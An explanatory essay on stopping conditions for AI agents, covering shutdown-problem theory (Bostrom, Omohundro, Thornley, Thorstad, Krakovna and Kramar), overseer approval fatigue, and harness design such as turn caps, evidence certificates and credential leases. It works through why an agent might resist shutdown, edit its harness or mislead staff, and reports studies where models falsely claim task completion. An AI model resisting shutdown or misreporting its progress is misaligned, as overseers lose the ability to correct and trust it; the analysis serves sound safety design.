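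The American philosopher John Martin Fischer replied in *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994) that Williams had overlooked repeatable pleasures. Climbing a mountain to prove that one can do it may be worth doing only once. But people can keep enjoying good food, music, sex and prayer throughout their lives if they leave enough time in between. An endless life could contain a mixture of such pleasures. It would have boring stretches, but so do ordinary lives that are well worth living.

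Neither argument applies to the supplier agent. Williams's argument depends on interests that wear out as a person satisfies them. The agent's objective doesn't wear out, because suppliers will keep moving and the ten-thousandth correct address fulfils it just as well as the first. Fischer's argument depends on appetites that fade and come back, but the agent needs no break before the next email.

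Both philosophers also asked whether an endless life would be worth wanting for the person living it. It is an open question whether an AI agent has a point of view from which its operation could be worth anything, but it can keep operating either way. Makropulos refused the dose because she was bored, but an objective that can always be pursued further would not give an agent a similar reason to stop.

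### The overseer gets tired

Fatigue in the people who supervise an AI system makes the system less likely to stop. A clerk who is too tired to work leaves the records until morning, but a supervisor who is too tired to read an agent's requests properly may keep clicking "approve", and the agent carries on.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) call this problem approval fatigue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. Supervisors often check an agent while doing their own work with it, and the agent produces more plans, tool requests and messages than they can read, so they take shortcuts. Experienced software developers, for example, have treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do.

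Supervisors may also lose the skills they need. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. If the clerk spends three years approving the agent's edits instead of making them, she may become worse at spotting a suspicious change of bank account. Mitchell and colleagues' position paper reports no experiment, and much of the research it cites concerns other kinds of automation. Decades of research support the general pattern, but the evidence on AI agents is still at an early stage.

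Asking for approval more often could make an agent less safe. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer of 125 actions that a coding agent might take, some of them dangerous. In one version, the reviewer caught every dangerous action among the first 25 requests, then became two percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. When the reviewer had to check all 125 actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. Sending only 64% of the actions for review gave the best result, with 42% of the dangerous ones getting through.

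Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve. No human reviewers took part, and Turan alone decided which actions counted as dangerous. After the failed replications of ego depletion, it would be unwise to trust a plausible fatigue curve that hasn't been measured in people.

The simulated reviewer also never gets a break. Under the same assumptions, five reviewers who took 25 requests each would catch everything. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating overseers and adding steps that make them think before they approve. The company could, for instance, require the clerk to type in a supplier's new account number from the original email rather than click a button.

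Rotation may not be enough if nearly all the requests are harmless. On the opportunity-cost theory, a reviewer who has approved 300 routine edits will feel that her attention would be better used elsewhere. She would be right about the typical request, but the rare fraudulent one does need her attention.

### Stopping without fatigue

People also stop for reasons unrelated to tiredness. A receptionist may hang up on an abusive caller in the first minute of her shift. In August 2025 Anthropic gave its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 a comparable ability in its consumer chat apps, letting them end a conversation if a user persisted with harmful or abusive requests.

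Anthropic directed the models to end a conversation only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect it had failed, or when the user asked them to. They were not to end one if somebody might be at imminent risk of harm. The user couldn't send further messages in an ended conversation, but could immediately start a new one or edit an earlier message and continue from there. The user's other conversations were unaffected. Ending a conversation was therefore a weak stop, like ending one run of the supplier agent when the next email will start another.

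Anthropic introduced the feature mainly as a precaution in case its models have welfare that matters morally, and said it was highly uncertain whether they do. In the company's tests before release, Claude Opus 4 tended to end harmful simulated conversations when it had the option, and it showed what the company called a pattern of apparent distress.

The model chooses to end a conversation if choosing just means selecting one of several available actions in response to the situation. Its ability to do this doesn't show that it minds abuse, because its training and Anthropic's instructions could produce the same behaviour without any feelings. The ability also gives the model very little control over its own operation. The model can close one chat under conditions Anthropic has set, but it can't withdraw from service, and Anthropic can remove the option at any time.

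## Why having a goal does not make a system stop

A machine built to finish one task may still need a separate stopping condition, because it can have reasons to carry on after finishing even a very small task. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Bostrom (2012) imagined a machine whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. In a later version, the goal is exactly one million.

Bostrom's machine can't give its own success a probability of 100%, because it may have miscounted its paperclips or one may be slightly bent. A recount would catch some of these mistakes and let the machine fix them, which raises the chance of success a little. The machine always takes the action with the highest expected value, which is the average value of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. If no other action would do more for its goal, it keeps counting, and it may gather extra resources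 to count with.

Suppose a finished task is worth 1, the machine initially assigns a 1% probability to not having finished, and each recount cuts that probability by 90%.

| Recount | Doubt before | Doubt after | Gain in expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.009 |
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.0009 |
| 3 | 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.00009 |

If each recount carries a penalty of 0.001, only the first is worth making, so the machine stops after one. With no penalty, each recount still brings a small gain, so the machine never stops. Even a penalty of one millionth would make it stop after four recounts.

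A clerk might have the same doubt about her count, but she would stop because she wants to go home. Bostrom's machine has only one goal, so recounting doesn't take time away from anything else.

One possible remedy is to lower the goal to a 99% probability of having made the paperclips. *A Little Puzzle about Termination*, a forum post, objects that the machine can't be certain that the probability has reached 99% either. That is a problem for a machine that tries to maximise its chance of having met the standard, but not for a harness that ends the run when the machine's own estimate passes 99%. The harness only has to read the estimate, so the run ends even if the estimate is wrong.

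A deadline also helps. If the paperclips have to be ready by midnight, a recount at one in the morning is worth nothing, because it is too late to fix any mistake. The machine may still count until midnight, however. Asking for the paperclips "as soon as possible" sets no limit.

### Goals that never run out

The supplier agent's task has no end, so uncertainty about the end plays no part, and the important factor is how much the agent would lose by stopping. In this section, saying that an agent values or wants something means only that it acts as though it does.

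How much the agent would lose depends on how much weight it gives to future rewards. Theorists describe this with a discount factor, a number g between 0 and 1 by which the agent multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay. If g is 0.999, a reward one step away counts for 99.9% of its full value, and a reward 693 steps away counts for about half.

Suppose the agent gets a reward r at every step, and after each step there is a chance h that someone shuts it down for good. This h is a hazard rate, with shutdown as the failure. Let V be the value of continuing from now on. The agent collects r at once. With probability 1 − h it is still running at the next step, where its prospects are again worth V, and the delay multiplies them by g. So:

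V = r + g(1 − h)V

Moving both V terms to the left and dividing gives:

V = r / (1 − g(1 − h))

With g at 0.999 and a 1% chance of shutdown at each step, V is about 91r. With no chance of shutdown, it is 1,000r. An agent that could permanently remove that risk would therefore sacrifice up to 909 steps' worth of reward to do so. A less patient agent, with a lower g, would give up far less.

| Discount factor | Value of continuing at 1% risk per step | Value at no risk | Most it would pay to remove the risk |
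|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.2r | 10r | 0.8r |
| 0.99 | 50r | 100r | 50r |
| 0.999 | 91r | 1,000r | 909r |

The formula for V, the value of continuing, doesn't include the agent's age. If a non-degrading agent has an open-ended task and a constant hazard rate h, V is the same at step 10,000 as at step 10. In a system that wore out, h would rise with age and V would fall, so an old system would have less to lose by stopping than a new one.

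A fixed end changes this. Suppose an agent with g at 0.999 can lower its chance of shutdown by one point for the coming step only, and faces no risk after that. If its task is open-ended, the reduction is always worth about 10r. If the task has a fixed end, the value depends on how many steps would follow the current one:

- with 1,000 steps to come, it is worth 6.3r;
- with 100, it is worth 0.95r;
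- with 10, it is worth 0.1r;
- at the last step, it is worth nothing.

A fixed end date works only if the agent can't change it. With ten steps left, making the task endless would be worth about 990r to the agent, so its incentive to avoid shutdown could become an incentive to change the date.

The formula also assumes that each step gives a positive reward. If the company's system gave the agent only penalties for errors, r would be negative, and the agent would do best to stop as soon as possible.

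### Continuing as a means to other ends

Survival matters to these agents only because it lets them collect more of something else. In an early general argument of this kind, Omohundro (2008) reasoned that an AI system that looks ahead will choose the actions it expects to serve its goals best, and that damage to the system would usually interfere with those goals. The abstract, on a page titled *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (2007), lists self-protection among several "drives", tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

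Bostrom developed the idea into his instrumental convergence thesis. Some intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that the agent might struggle to resist. He pointed out that people don't have a drive to fill in their tax returns, but most do it because not doing it would interfere with their other plans.

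Bostrom also noted that software can make exact copies of itself, so it may have little reason to preserve any particular copy. It has more reason to preserve its goals, since it is more likely to achieve them later if it still has them. If the company replaces the supplier agent with another that keeps the records just as accurately, the first agent's goal gives it no reason to object, but it would have a reason to resist if the replacement would do the job worse or if nobody would do it.

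The instrumental convergence thesis claims that power would help with many goals, and that agents with those goals will therefore pursue it at any cost. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts the first claim for the sake of argument but denies the second. He writes that money would help him with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

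In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) applies the same point to shutdown. An agent may have several goals, and some may conflict with staying in operation, such as respect for what people want. Showing that survival helps with one goal therefore doesn't show that it helps with the whole set. He mainly challenges the argument that AI systems would resist shutdown even when their actions were about to cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. That argument needs further support, since such a disaster would thwart many of the goals an agent might have.

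An agent's other goals lead it to accept shutdown only if they outweigh the value of continuing. Suppose the supplier agent's respect for the company makes disobeying a shutdown order as bad for it as losing 200 steps of reward, or 200r. If it faces a 1% risk of shutdown at every later step, continuing is worth 91r to it, and it complies. If resisting once would remove that risk for good, continuing is worth 1,000r, and it resists even though it respects the company just as much.

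Thorstad's objection shows that the usefulness of survival does not imply that nearly every capable agent will resist shutdown. But an agent that pursues an open-ended task and gives weight to the future still has a reason to keep running, and designers need to make sure that something else outweighs that reason.

### Thornley's theorems

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) examines what an agent would have to be like to be useful without having any preference about its own shutdown. Thornley considers an agent with a shutdown button. The agent can leave the button alone, which might mean a 50% chance that someone presses it. It can also try to prevent people from pressing it, which might reduce the chance to 10%, or try to get it pressed, which might raise the chance to 90%. At first, Thornley assumes that interfering requires no sacrifice from the agent and has no other effect on its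 future.

His first theorem has six conditions. In them, a "prospect" is a set of possible futures with their probabilities.

- The agent's preference between two prospects doesn't depend on which other prospects are available.
- It thinks at least one step ahead and judges each action by what it expects to follow.
- It doesn't mind whether it has tried to interfere with the button, as long as everything else is the same.
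- If it is indifferent between two prospects, shifting probability from one to the other makes no difference to it.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- If it prefers A to B, it also prefers a higher chance of A and a correspondingly lower chance of B.

Thornley proved that an agent meeting all six conditions will try to prevent the button from being pressed whenever it prefers the future in which it keeps running, and will try to get the button pressed whenever it prefers the future in which it shuts down. In the example, an agent that prefers to keep running has a 90% chance of doing so if it tries to prevent the press, and a 50% chance if it leaves the button alone.

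An agent that didn't care either way would avoid both results. Thornley's second theorem shows why this is hard to arrange across many situations. It keeps the first and fifth conditions and adds completeness, which means the agent either prefers one of any two prospects to the other or is exactly indifferent between them. If such an agent is indifferent between X and Y, it must prefer Z to Y whenever it prefers Z to X.

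Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts. Its life can be short or long, and it finds between zero and five facts in either case. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer in lives of the same length. A short life can be paired with a long one in 36 ways. The agent can be indifferent in at most six of these pairs, because each short life can tie with at most one long life. In the other 30 or more, it prefers either the short life or the long one, which by the first theorem gives it a reason to interfere with the button.

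In practice, interfering with a shutdown button takes time and effort that the agent could spend on its task. Thornley's third theorem allows for this. It keeps completeness, transitivity and the first condition, and assumes that the agent cares only about how well it does at each step and when it is shut down. It also assumes that the agent is patient enough to sometimes accept less now to get more later.

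Suppose the fact-finding agent can discover 50 facts now, after which someone will shut it down. It could instead spend this step preventing the shutdown and discover 101 facts in the next step. It will give up the 50 facts to stay on if it is patient enough, which here means a discount factor g above 50/101, or about 0.495. With g at 0.999, it would give up as many as 100 facts.

The more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice to prevent or bring about a shutdown. But patience also helps make an agent useful. A supplier agent with no regard for next month would never spend a minute checking a bank account to prevent a fraud three weeks later. Thornley thinks that training impatient agents is promising, but developers would have to make sure that interfering with the button always required a greater sacrifice than the agent was willing to make.

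An agent that reliably leaves the button alone must violate at least one of the theorems' conditions, and Thornley proposed looking for solutions by examining each condition in turn. Some designs, for example, drop the completeness condition so that the agent has no preference between running for a shorter or longer time.

### What a request to stop tells the agent

Developers could try to break the third condition of the first theorem, which looks like the easiest to break, by training the agent not to interfere with its button. Thornley doubts that this would give enough assurance, because there are so many ways to interfere. An agent that has learned not to block the button might still hide its mistakes, mislead the person in charge or build a decoy button. Training might teach it to avoid each method developers had tested without teaching it to avoid interference in general. Even a general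 aversion might be too weak if the agent found an unusually good opportunity to advance its goal.

Thorstad objects that the theorem leaves out the fact that a person has asked the agent to stop. When his dog picks up something disgusting on a walk, the dog prefers eating it to dropping it. But once Thorstad tells the dog to drop it, its preference changes and it prefers to obey.

A request could have this effect on an AI agent in two ways. First, if the agent gives weight to what people want, ignoring the request is worse than carrying on when nobody has objected, so the third condition no longer holds. Second, people seldom rush to switch off a system that is working well, so an urgent request is evidence that continuing could do serious harm.

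How strong that evidence has to be depends on what the agent expects to gain by continuing. Suppose the agent counts the harm as a loss of 1,000r. If it expects to gain 91r when there is no harm, it should stop if it thinks the chance of harm is above 8.3%. At 8.3%, the expected gain and the expected loss are both about 83r. If it expects to gain 1,000r instead, it should stop only if it thinks the chance is above 50%. The same request may therefore be enough to stop one agent but not another.

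The numbers apply only if the agent cares about the harm. An agent that values only accurate records may believe the warning and carry on, because it doesn't count the harm as a loss. A request to stop may also carry very little information. If the company wants to stop the supplier agent to save money, the request isn't evidence that the agent has made a mistake, and any reason to comply has to come from respect for the company's wishes.

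An agent might also interfere with stop requests before anyone sends one, so that none arrives to change its mind. But if the agent cares about avoiding harm and expects such requests to be informative, it has a reason to keep receiving them, just as a driver has a reason to keep the oil warning light working.

Thorstad's objection shows that a competent agent can fail one of the theorem's six conditions, or come to prefer shutdown after a warning. This doesn't refute the theorem, which describes what follows from those conditions. Thornley's worry about training also still applies. Developers may want an agent to respect shutdown requests but be unable to confirm that it will in situations they haven't tested.

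### Situations unlike training

Both of Thorstad's objections so far depend on what agents come to value. Developers don't usually program an AI agent's goals directly. They reward some behaviour during training, and the agent may learn a goal that fits those rewards but isn't the one they intended.

For example, researchers trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game, on levels where a coin always lay at the far end, and rewarded it for reaching the coin. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the end of the level instead of going to the coin. Both goals, reaching the coin and reaching the end, were consistent with everything in its training.

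Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, asked what a trained agent would do if it could choose to shut down in a new situation. They considered every goal under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. These goals must match on the states the agent visited in training, but they can assign any rewards to other states.

Their proof compares the shutdown state with states the agent can return to again and again. It works in four steps:

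1. Take a goal under which the agent shuts down. The reward for the shutdown state must be high, because the agent collects it only once.
2. Swap this reward with the reward for a state the agent can keep revisiting. Neither state occurred in training, so the new goal fits the training equally well.
3. The agent can now collect the high reward repeatedly by staying on, so it avoids shutdown.
4. Repeat the swap for each suitable state. If there are n of them, every goal that leads to shutdown has at least n counterparts that lead the agent to avoid it.

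At least n/(n + 1) of the goals therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown. With nine suitable states, that is 90%.

The discount factor, g, determines which states are suitable. For a state to be suitable, the agent's visits to it, discounted for delay, must add up to more than one. Suppose the agent can visit a state every ten steps, starting at the tenth. With g at 0.9, the discounted visits add up to only about 0.6, so the state isn't suitable. With g at 0.99 they add up to about 9.6, and with g at 0.999 to nearly 100. As g approaches 1, the total grows without limit, so every state that the agent can reach and keep revisiting eventually becomes suitable.

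Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal, and that training picks this goal at random from all those consistent with its training. They also assume that there are finitely many states and actions, that rewards are never negative, that the discount factor is high, and that the agent can't get back from the new situation to any state it visited in training.

Thorstad rejects Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that goals are chosen at random. Suppose a person finds someone's pet snake unattended. She has never been in this situation, but she has learned not to steal, so she will almost certainly walk away. Under the assumption, she would be as likely to have a goal that favours stealing the snake as one that favours leaving it, and adding other bad options, such as using the snake to frighten children, would make her even less likely to walk away.

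Thorstad argues that training doesn't usually work like that in today's language models, because they learn general concepts and apply them to new cases. A model that has learned to respect one kind of shutdown request will probably respect a similar one. So 90% is a poor estimate of how often real agents would avoid shutdown. It is the share of goals in an idealised set, and training may make some of those goals far more likely than others.

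CoinRun still shows that an agent can learn the wrong general rule. Thorstad replies that the clearest examples come from very simple systems, and that models with broader training are less likely to make such mistakes. He agrees that training may include too few shutdown requests, and that adding more could make agents safer. Researchers then have to measure how far an agent's good behaviour extends beyond its training. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) starts with an agent that doesn't resist shutdown and analyses mathematically how fragile that behaviour is.

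### Wanting to continue and being able to resist

The theorems concern agents with stable preferences that choose the best available action by their own standards, and nobody knows how closely a language model in a harness fits this description. *The Veto Variable* (2026) calls it an open empirical question whether advanced trained systems represent shutdown as a loss. It also cites Alexander Turner, whose theorems Krakovna and Kramar built on. Turner argues that trained agents don't necessarily pursue the reward that shaped them, so a proof about maximising reward may not apply to them.

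Even an agent that strongly prefers to keep running may have no way to act on that preference. Thornley gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. As far as anyone can tell, it doesn't know that people could switch it off, and it couldn't stop them if it did. Whether MuZero shuts down depends almost entirely on what people want. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) likewise separate the possible value of continued operation from a system's capability, autonomy and access to the outside world.

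If the supplier agent can only read emails and edit addresses, the company can revoke its credentials whatever the agent prefers. If the agent could also edit its own harness, it could resist directly, and if it could write to staff, it could resist less obviously by sending the person in charge a misleading report about what would happen if it stopped. The company can limit these permissions without knowing whether the agent wants anything. It still needs to test whether the agent stops when told to, because a badly written harness can keep an agent running even if the agent has no preference about continuing.

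## Stopping conditions within a task

The supplier agent's overall task never ends, but dealing with one email does. If each email starts its own run, the harness needs a rule for ending that run. It can apply several, at different points in the loop:

1. Before calling the model, the harness checks whether the run has used up its allowance of turns, time or money.
2. If the model declares the task finished, the harness either accepts this or checks the result first. If the check fails, the loop continues.
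3. If the model asks for a tool instead, the harness can compare the request and its result with those of the previous round to see whether anything is changing.

| Stopping condition | What it measures | What it misses | What a stop means |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own judgment | Whether the model's output signals completion | Mistakes the model hasn't noticed | Claimed success |
| An external check of the result | Whether the result meets written requirements | Anything the requirements leave out | Success, as far as the requirements go |
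| A cap on turns, time or money | Resources used | Whether the work is done | Containment of a failure |
| Detection of no progress | Whether recent actions and results repeat | Useless activity that keeps changing | Containment, unless another check confirms the result |

An agent's whole deployment also needs a limit, such as an expiry date, because none of these conditions shows whether the company still wants the agent on the job.

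### The model's own judgment

*The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) examined how 17 widely used agent frameworks, which are toolkits for building harnesses, decide whether to continue. In 13 of them, the decision normally depends on the model's output. Some look for a set phrase, some give the model a "finish" tool, and others stop when the model replies without asking for a tool. Three frameworks use the program's own state or a counter, and the documentation for the last one didn't explain how a normal run ends. Wang and colleagues picked well-known frameworks rather than a random sample, so the count is not an estimate for agents in general.

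A model that replies without requesting a tool may have finished, but it may also have a question or have lost track of the task. OpenHands, a coding agent, records such a reply as "finished", although it has a separate status for an agent that is stuck. The supplier agent could write "I will now confirm the account number" without making a tool request, and the company's log would show the job as completed.

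Wang and colleagues tested how accurately models report their progress by having them handle telecoms support cases with a simulated customer. The models had to end every reply to the customer with a tag for the stage of the task: gathering information, ready to act, partly done or completed. A program compared each tag with the actual state of the simulated system.

Of the eleven models that did the full set of cases, four usually left out the tag. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were right more than 90% of the time before they acted and about 88% of the time once the task was complete, but only 6% and 12% of the time in between. After the researchers removed formatting that their program couldn't read, the newer GPT-6 Astra was right in every mid-task reply but in only 48% of replies after completion.

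Most mid-task errors would not have ended a run, because the tag was for a stage that had already passed. Among the five models that did worst mid-task, 10% to 18% of the wrong tags marked the task as complete. For GPT-4.1, that is roughly 9% to 17% of all its mid-task reports. A harness that relied on Astra's tags would more often have run too long, since Astra's wrong tags after completion were all for an earlier stage.

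Circumstances can also affect whether a model falsely reports that it has completed a task. In scripted tasks with nine models, the researchers took away a tool the model needed and assigned the remaining step to another system. False reports of completion rose from 6% to 64%, although the task was no closer to being finished. If the finance department has to approve new bank accounts, the supplier agent might likewise report success once it has passed on the request.

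### Requiring evidence

A harness can refuse to take the model's word for it. Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, tested a rule under which an agent has to submit a certificate before it can declare a task complete. The certificate lists the agent's claims and the records that support them. For the supplier agent, one claim might be that supplier 4417's address is now 12 Mill Lane, with references to the supplier's email and to the database entry after the edit. An ordinary program, not a language model, then checks that:

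- the certificate has a claim for every item on a list of requirements;
- the records it cites exist, belong to this task and come from tool calls that succeeded;
- the records concern the right supplier and the right dates;
- working out each claim again from the records gives the same value.

If any check fails, the run continues. The agent doesn't write the list of requirements, so it can't make the task easier by leaving one out.

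In 36 artificial tasks, Liu first planted eight kinds of fault, such as a missing answer or a value altered after the agent retrieved it. The certificate check accepted none of the 288 faulty results, while a completion check taken from existing agent software accepted 252. Liu acknowledges that the comparison favours the certificate, because the planted faults closely match the rules it enforces.

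A valid certificate shows that an answer follows from the records, but the records may be false. If a fraudster emails a new bank account number, the supplier agent can copy it correctly, cite the email and pass every check. The company could also require that someone has phoned the supplier on a number already on file, but it has to think of this in advance.

The method also requires a task that somebody can write requirements for, such as "Make this record match this email." "Keep the records accurate" doesn't qualify because the company would already have to know every supplier's correct details to check it.

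### Limits on turns, time and money

A cap on turns, time or spending works even if nobody can define success. The harness keeps a count and ends the run when it reaches the limit, whatever state the work is in. Wang and colleagues describe such a limit as a backstop, and reaching it is not evidence that the agent has completed its task.

A limit on turns is a poor way to control cost. Suppose each turn adds 2,000 tokens to the context, and the provider charges for the whole context on every call. Twenty turns then use 420,000 input tokens, and 40 turns use 1.64 million, so doubling the cap nearly quadruples the possible bill. A spending limit avoids this problem, but it won't end a run that is waiting for a server that never replies. A time limit will, though it can also cut off useful work when the server is merely slow.

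Default limits vary widely. According to Wang and colleagues, Microsoft's Semantic Kernel stops after 5 rounds, Vercel's toolkit after 20 steps, and OpenHands after 500. The default may not suit a company's task. If the supplier agent normally needs six turns for an email, a cap of 5 will interrupt most of its work, and a cap of 500 will let a run that has gone wrong continue for more than 80 times the normal number of turns.

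### When the limit does not cover the loop

A program can contain a limit and still loop forever. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for such loops in 6,549 agent projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Their static analysis tool, which examines code without running it, traced the routes by which an agent could return to another model or tool call, including routes that a framework creates implicitly. It then checked whether an effective limit applied to each route.

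The tool found 340 candidates, which a language model narrowed to 74. Two of the researchers inspected these by hand and confirmed 68 unbounded loops in 47 projects, with at least one in each of the eight frameworks the study covered. Of the 68 loops, 17 retried after an error, 16 kept responding to the model's requests for tools, and 14 were conversations between agents with no limit on turns.

One of the loops is in an assistant published by NVIDIA. If the model returns an empty answer, the code adds the message "Respond with a real output" to the context and calls the model again. The code doesn't limit the number of attempts. The loop normally ends when the model produces something usable, but Hou and colleagues don't count this as a limit because it depends on the model's output.

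In bisheng, another of the projects, the code keeps calling the model as long as the model's responses include web search requests. The code has a break command, but it ends only the inner loop that goes through the model's tool requests, and the outer loop that calls the model continues.

The supplier agent could have the same fault even with a working cap. Suppose each attempt to update a record is capped at 20 turns, and a separate program checks the edit and starts a new attempt if it finds an error. If the program wrongly rejects every edit, the agent will use up to 20 turns, start again, and never stop, because the turn count resets with each attempt. Adding a limit of five attempts would hold the total to at most 100 turns.

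A loop can also involve systems outside the agent. The agent might send each supplier a confirmation, and a supplier's automatic reply might start a new run, which sends another confirmation. Every run would finish properly in a few turns, so at one exchange a minute, the agent would complete 1,440 runs a day without reaching its turn cap. To catch this, the company would have to count runs per supplier or emails per hour, as well as turns within a run.

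The 47 projects are 0.7% of those that Hou and colleagues searched, but this figure does not measure how often agents get stuck, because static analysis shows only that a loop could continue without limit. The NVIDIA assistant, for example, might go through a million conversations without the model returning two empty answers in a row. The projects may also vary widely in use, from thousands of users to none.

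The number of faulty projects could also be higher than this figure. When Hou and colleagues reviewed warnings from two other detection methods, they confirmed seven loops that their own tool had missed. The tool found only 64 and 60 of the 68 in two repeat runs, because the language model filtered the candidates differently. The search was also limited to Python projects with at least one star, GitHub's version of a bookmark.

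A clean result would mean even less for the supplier agent. Hou and colleagues filtered out loops that keep a service running, since these are supposed to continue. If the company had set up the agent to run endlessly and check the inbox every minute, its main loop would probably have been filtered out too. They also excluded agents that achieve nothing in ways that can't be seen in the code, such as rewriting a correct address in a slightly different format.

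### Detecting that nothing is changing

A harness can look for signs of useless activity while the agent is running. Zheng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoop*, built a controller that compares each round of tool calls with the one before. If the agent used the same tools in both rounds, the controller scores how similar their inputs were, and does the same for the results. For two texts x and y, the score is:

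similarity = 0.55 × Lex(x, y) + 0.45 × Jac(x, y)

Lex measures how similar the texts' wording is, from 0 to 1. Jac is the number of distinct words or symbols the texts share, divided by the number that appear in either.

Suppose the agent looks up two suppliers in a row, with the inputs "find supplier 4417 address" and "find supplier 4418 address". They share three of five distinct words, so Jac is 0.6. If Lex is 0.96, the overall score is about 0.80. The agent is making progress, because it needs both addresses, but a harness that stopped it at scores of 0.75 or higher would interrupt this useful work.

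Zheng and colleagues reduce this risk by also requiring stable results and having a language model check whether the answer is complete. If information is missing, the controller lets the agent call another tool. If the agent has the information but hasn't used it, the controller tells it to write the answer. If the answer is complete and the last two rounds match, the controller ends the run.

In tests with two models on 1,855 requests from three collections of tasks, the controller cut token use by up to 88% and tool calls by up to 77% compared with other ways of running the agents. With one of the models, Qwen3.6, it was not always the most accurate option. The controller marked the requirements as met in 98.6% of requests in one collection, but that is its own assessment, and some of those answers may have been wrong.

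Because the controller compares only neighbouring rounds, it can't detect repetition when an agent alternates between searching the database and rereading the email, even if the agent learns nothing new. The controller therefore also caps the number of rounds. When it reaches the cap, it returns an answer based on whatever evidence the agent has gathered. OpenAI's toolkit for building agents raises an error instead. That would be safer for a half-updated supplier record, because an ordinary-looking answer wouldn't show that the harness cut the run short.

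An agent that is waiting can look like one that is stuck. If the supplier agent checks its inbox every minute overnight, it makes the same call and gets the same empty result hundreds of times, even though it is doing what the company wants. The simplest solution is to have ordinary software check the inbox and start a run only when an email arrives. Repetition within a run is then more likely to be a sign that the agent is stuck.

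### Stopping too early

An agent that stops too early may leave a record half updated or report a success that never happened. In one of Wang and colleagues' telecoms cases, the task was to restore a fast internet connection, which meant at least 200 megabits per second. The model measured 27.5 and reported that it was done, and the harness then ended the run.

Runs can also stop early because the harness misinterprets the model's output. Wang and colleagues ran eight models on 12 artificial tasks under different stopping rules. Under a rule that ended the agent's turn when it made no tool request, 45.5% of runs stalled because the model wrote a message when it should have acted. When agents instead had to include an explicit progress marker, they completed 13 percentage points fewer tasks, and 23% of their runs ended because the marker was missing. The extra instructions these agents received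 may explain part of the difference.

A harness that never accepts completion would prevent every early stop, so a useful test has to count both stopping too early and continuing too long. Liu did this in a second experiment, which started agents on artificial tasks either when the evidence was already sufficient or when it wasn't. Each agent could make up to four decisions and three more tool calls. The main analysis covered 22 tasks, with three runs from each starting point.

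| How the harness decided | Stopped too early, out of 66 unfinished starts | Continued needlessly, out of 66 finished starts | Properly completed, out of 132 | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing completion check | 47 | 0 | 84 | 1.02 |
| The same check, with an attempt to recover when stuck | 40 | 0 | 92 | 1.09 |
| A language model that read the full record | 18 | 21 | 64 | 2.34 |
| Evidence certificate | 0 | 0 | 97 | 1.99 |

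The trade-off is clearest for the language model that read the full record. It allowed fewer than half as many early stops as the existing check, but it rejected nearly a third of finished tasks and had the fewest proper completions.

The certificate avoided both errors, though it was helped by artificial tasks with exact requirements. It accepted all 66 runs that started with the task already finished, so the other 31 of the 97 proper completions must have started unfinished. The agent never completed the remaining 35 unfinished tasks. Compared with the existing check with recovery, the certificate took about 0.9 more turns per run and cost an extra quarter of a cent. The extra cost is small if a wrong bank account could cost the company thousands of dollars.

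An agent that keeps checking its work can damage a correct result, so more checking isn't always better. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a supplier record is wrong when the agent first declares it finished. Another round of checking corrects a wrong record half the time, but spoils a correct one 0.5% of the time. If a wrong record costs the company $200 on average, the first extra round saves about $1.02, the second 50 cents, the third 25 cents and the fourth 12 cents. If each round costs 20 cents, the agent should stop after three extra rounds.

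Even if the rounds were free, the chance of an error would never fall below about 1%, because the agent would eventually spoil records as fast as it corrected them. The best stopping point depends on how often the agent introduces errors, which the company can estimate by having someone check a sample of records before and after an extra round. A spending cap can enforce the limit, but it has to be high enough for the agent to do the work, especially since some models treat a warning about the remaining budget as pressure to finish.

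## Expiry dates and renewal for whole systems

Somebody has to withdraw the supplier agent to end its whole deployment, not just one run. If the employee who set it up has left, perhaps nobody will. With an expiry date, the agent stops after a set period unless someone renews it.

Suppose the company issues the agent's database credentials for three months at a time and asks the agent's owner to renew them. When the owner has left and nobody replies, the credentials expire and the database rejects the agent's edits. If nobody minds, the company didn't need the agent. If somebody in finance complains that the addresses are out of date, the company knows who still wants the agent and can make that person responsible for it.

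### Four kinds of expiry

| Kind | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed end date | The system runs until a date set in advance | Whoever sets the date has to guess how long the system will be useful |
| Lease | Permission lasts for a set period, and someone can renew it | Renewal can become automatic |
| Missing signal | The system stops when a regular signal fails to arrive | A broken connection has the same effect as a decision to stop |
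| Hop limit | A counter travels with a message or task and falls by one at each step | A new message or copy may start with a full counter |

Computer scientists have used leases since at least 1989, when Cary Gray and David Cheriton described them for files shared between machines. A lease let a machine rely on its own copy of a file for a short period, during which the server needed that machine's approval before changing the original. If the machine crashed, the server only had to wait for the lease to run out.

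A missing-signal stop works like the pedal that a train driver has to keep pressing. If the driver collapses, the brakes come on. For an AI agent, it matters who or what sends the signal, because a program that sends one every minute shows only that it is running, not that anyone still wants the agent to run.

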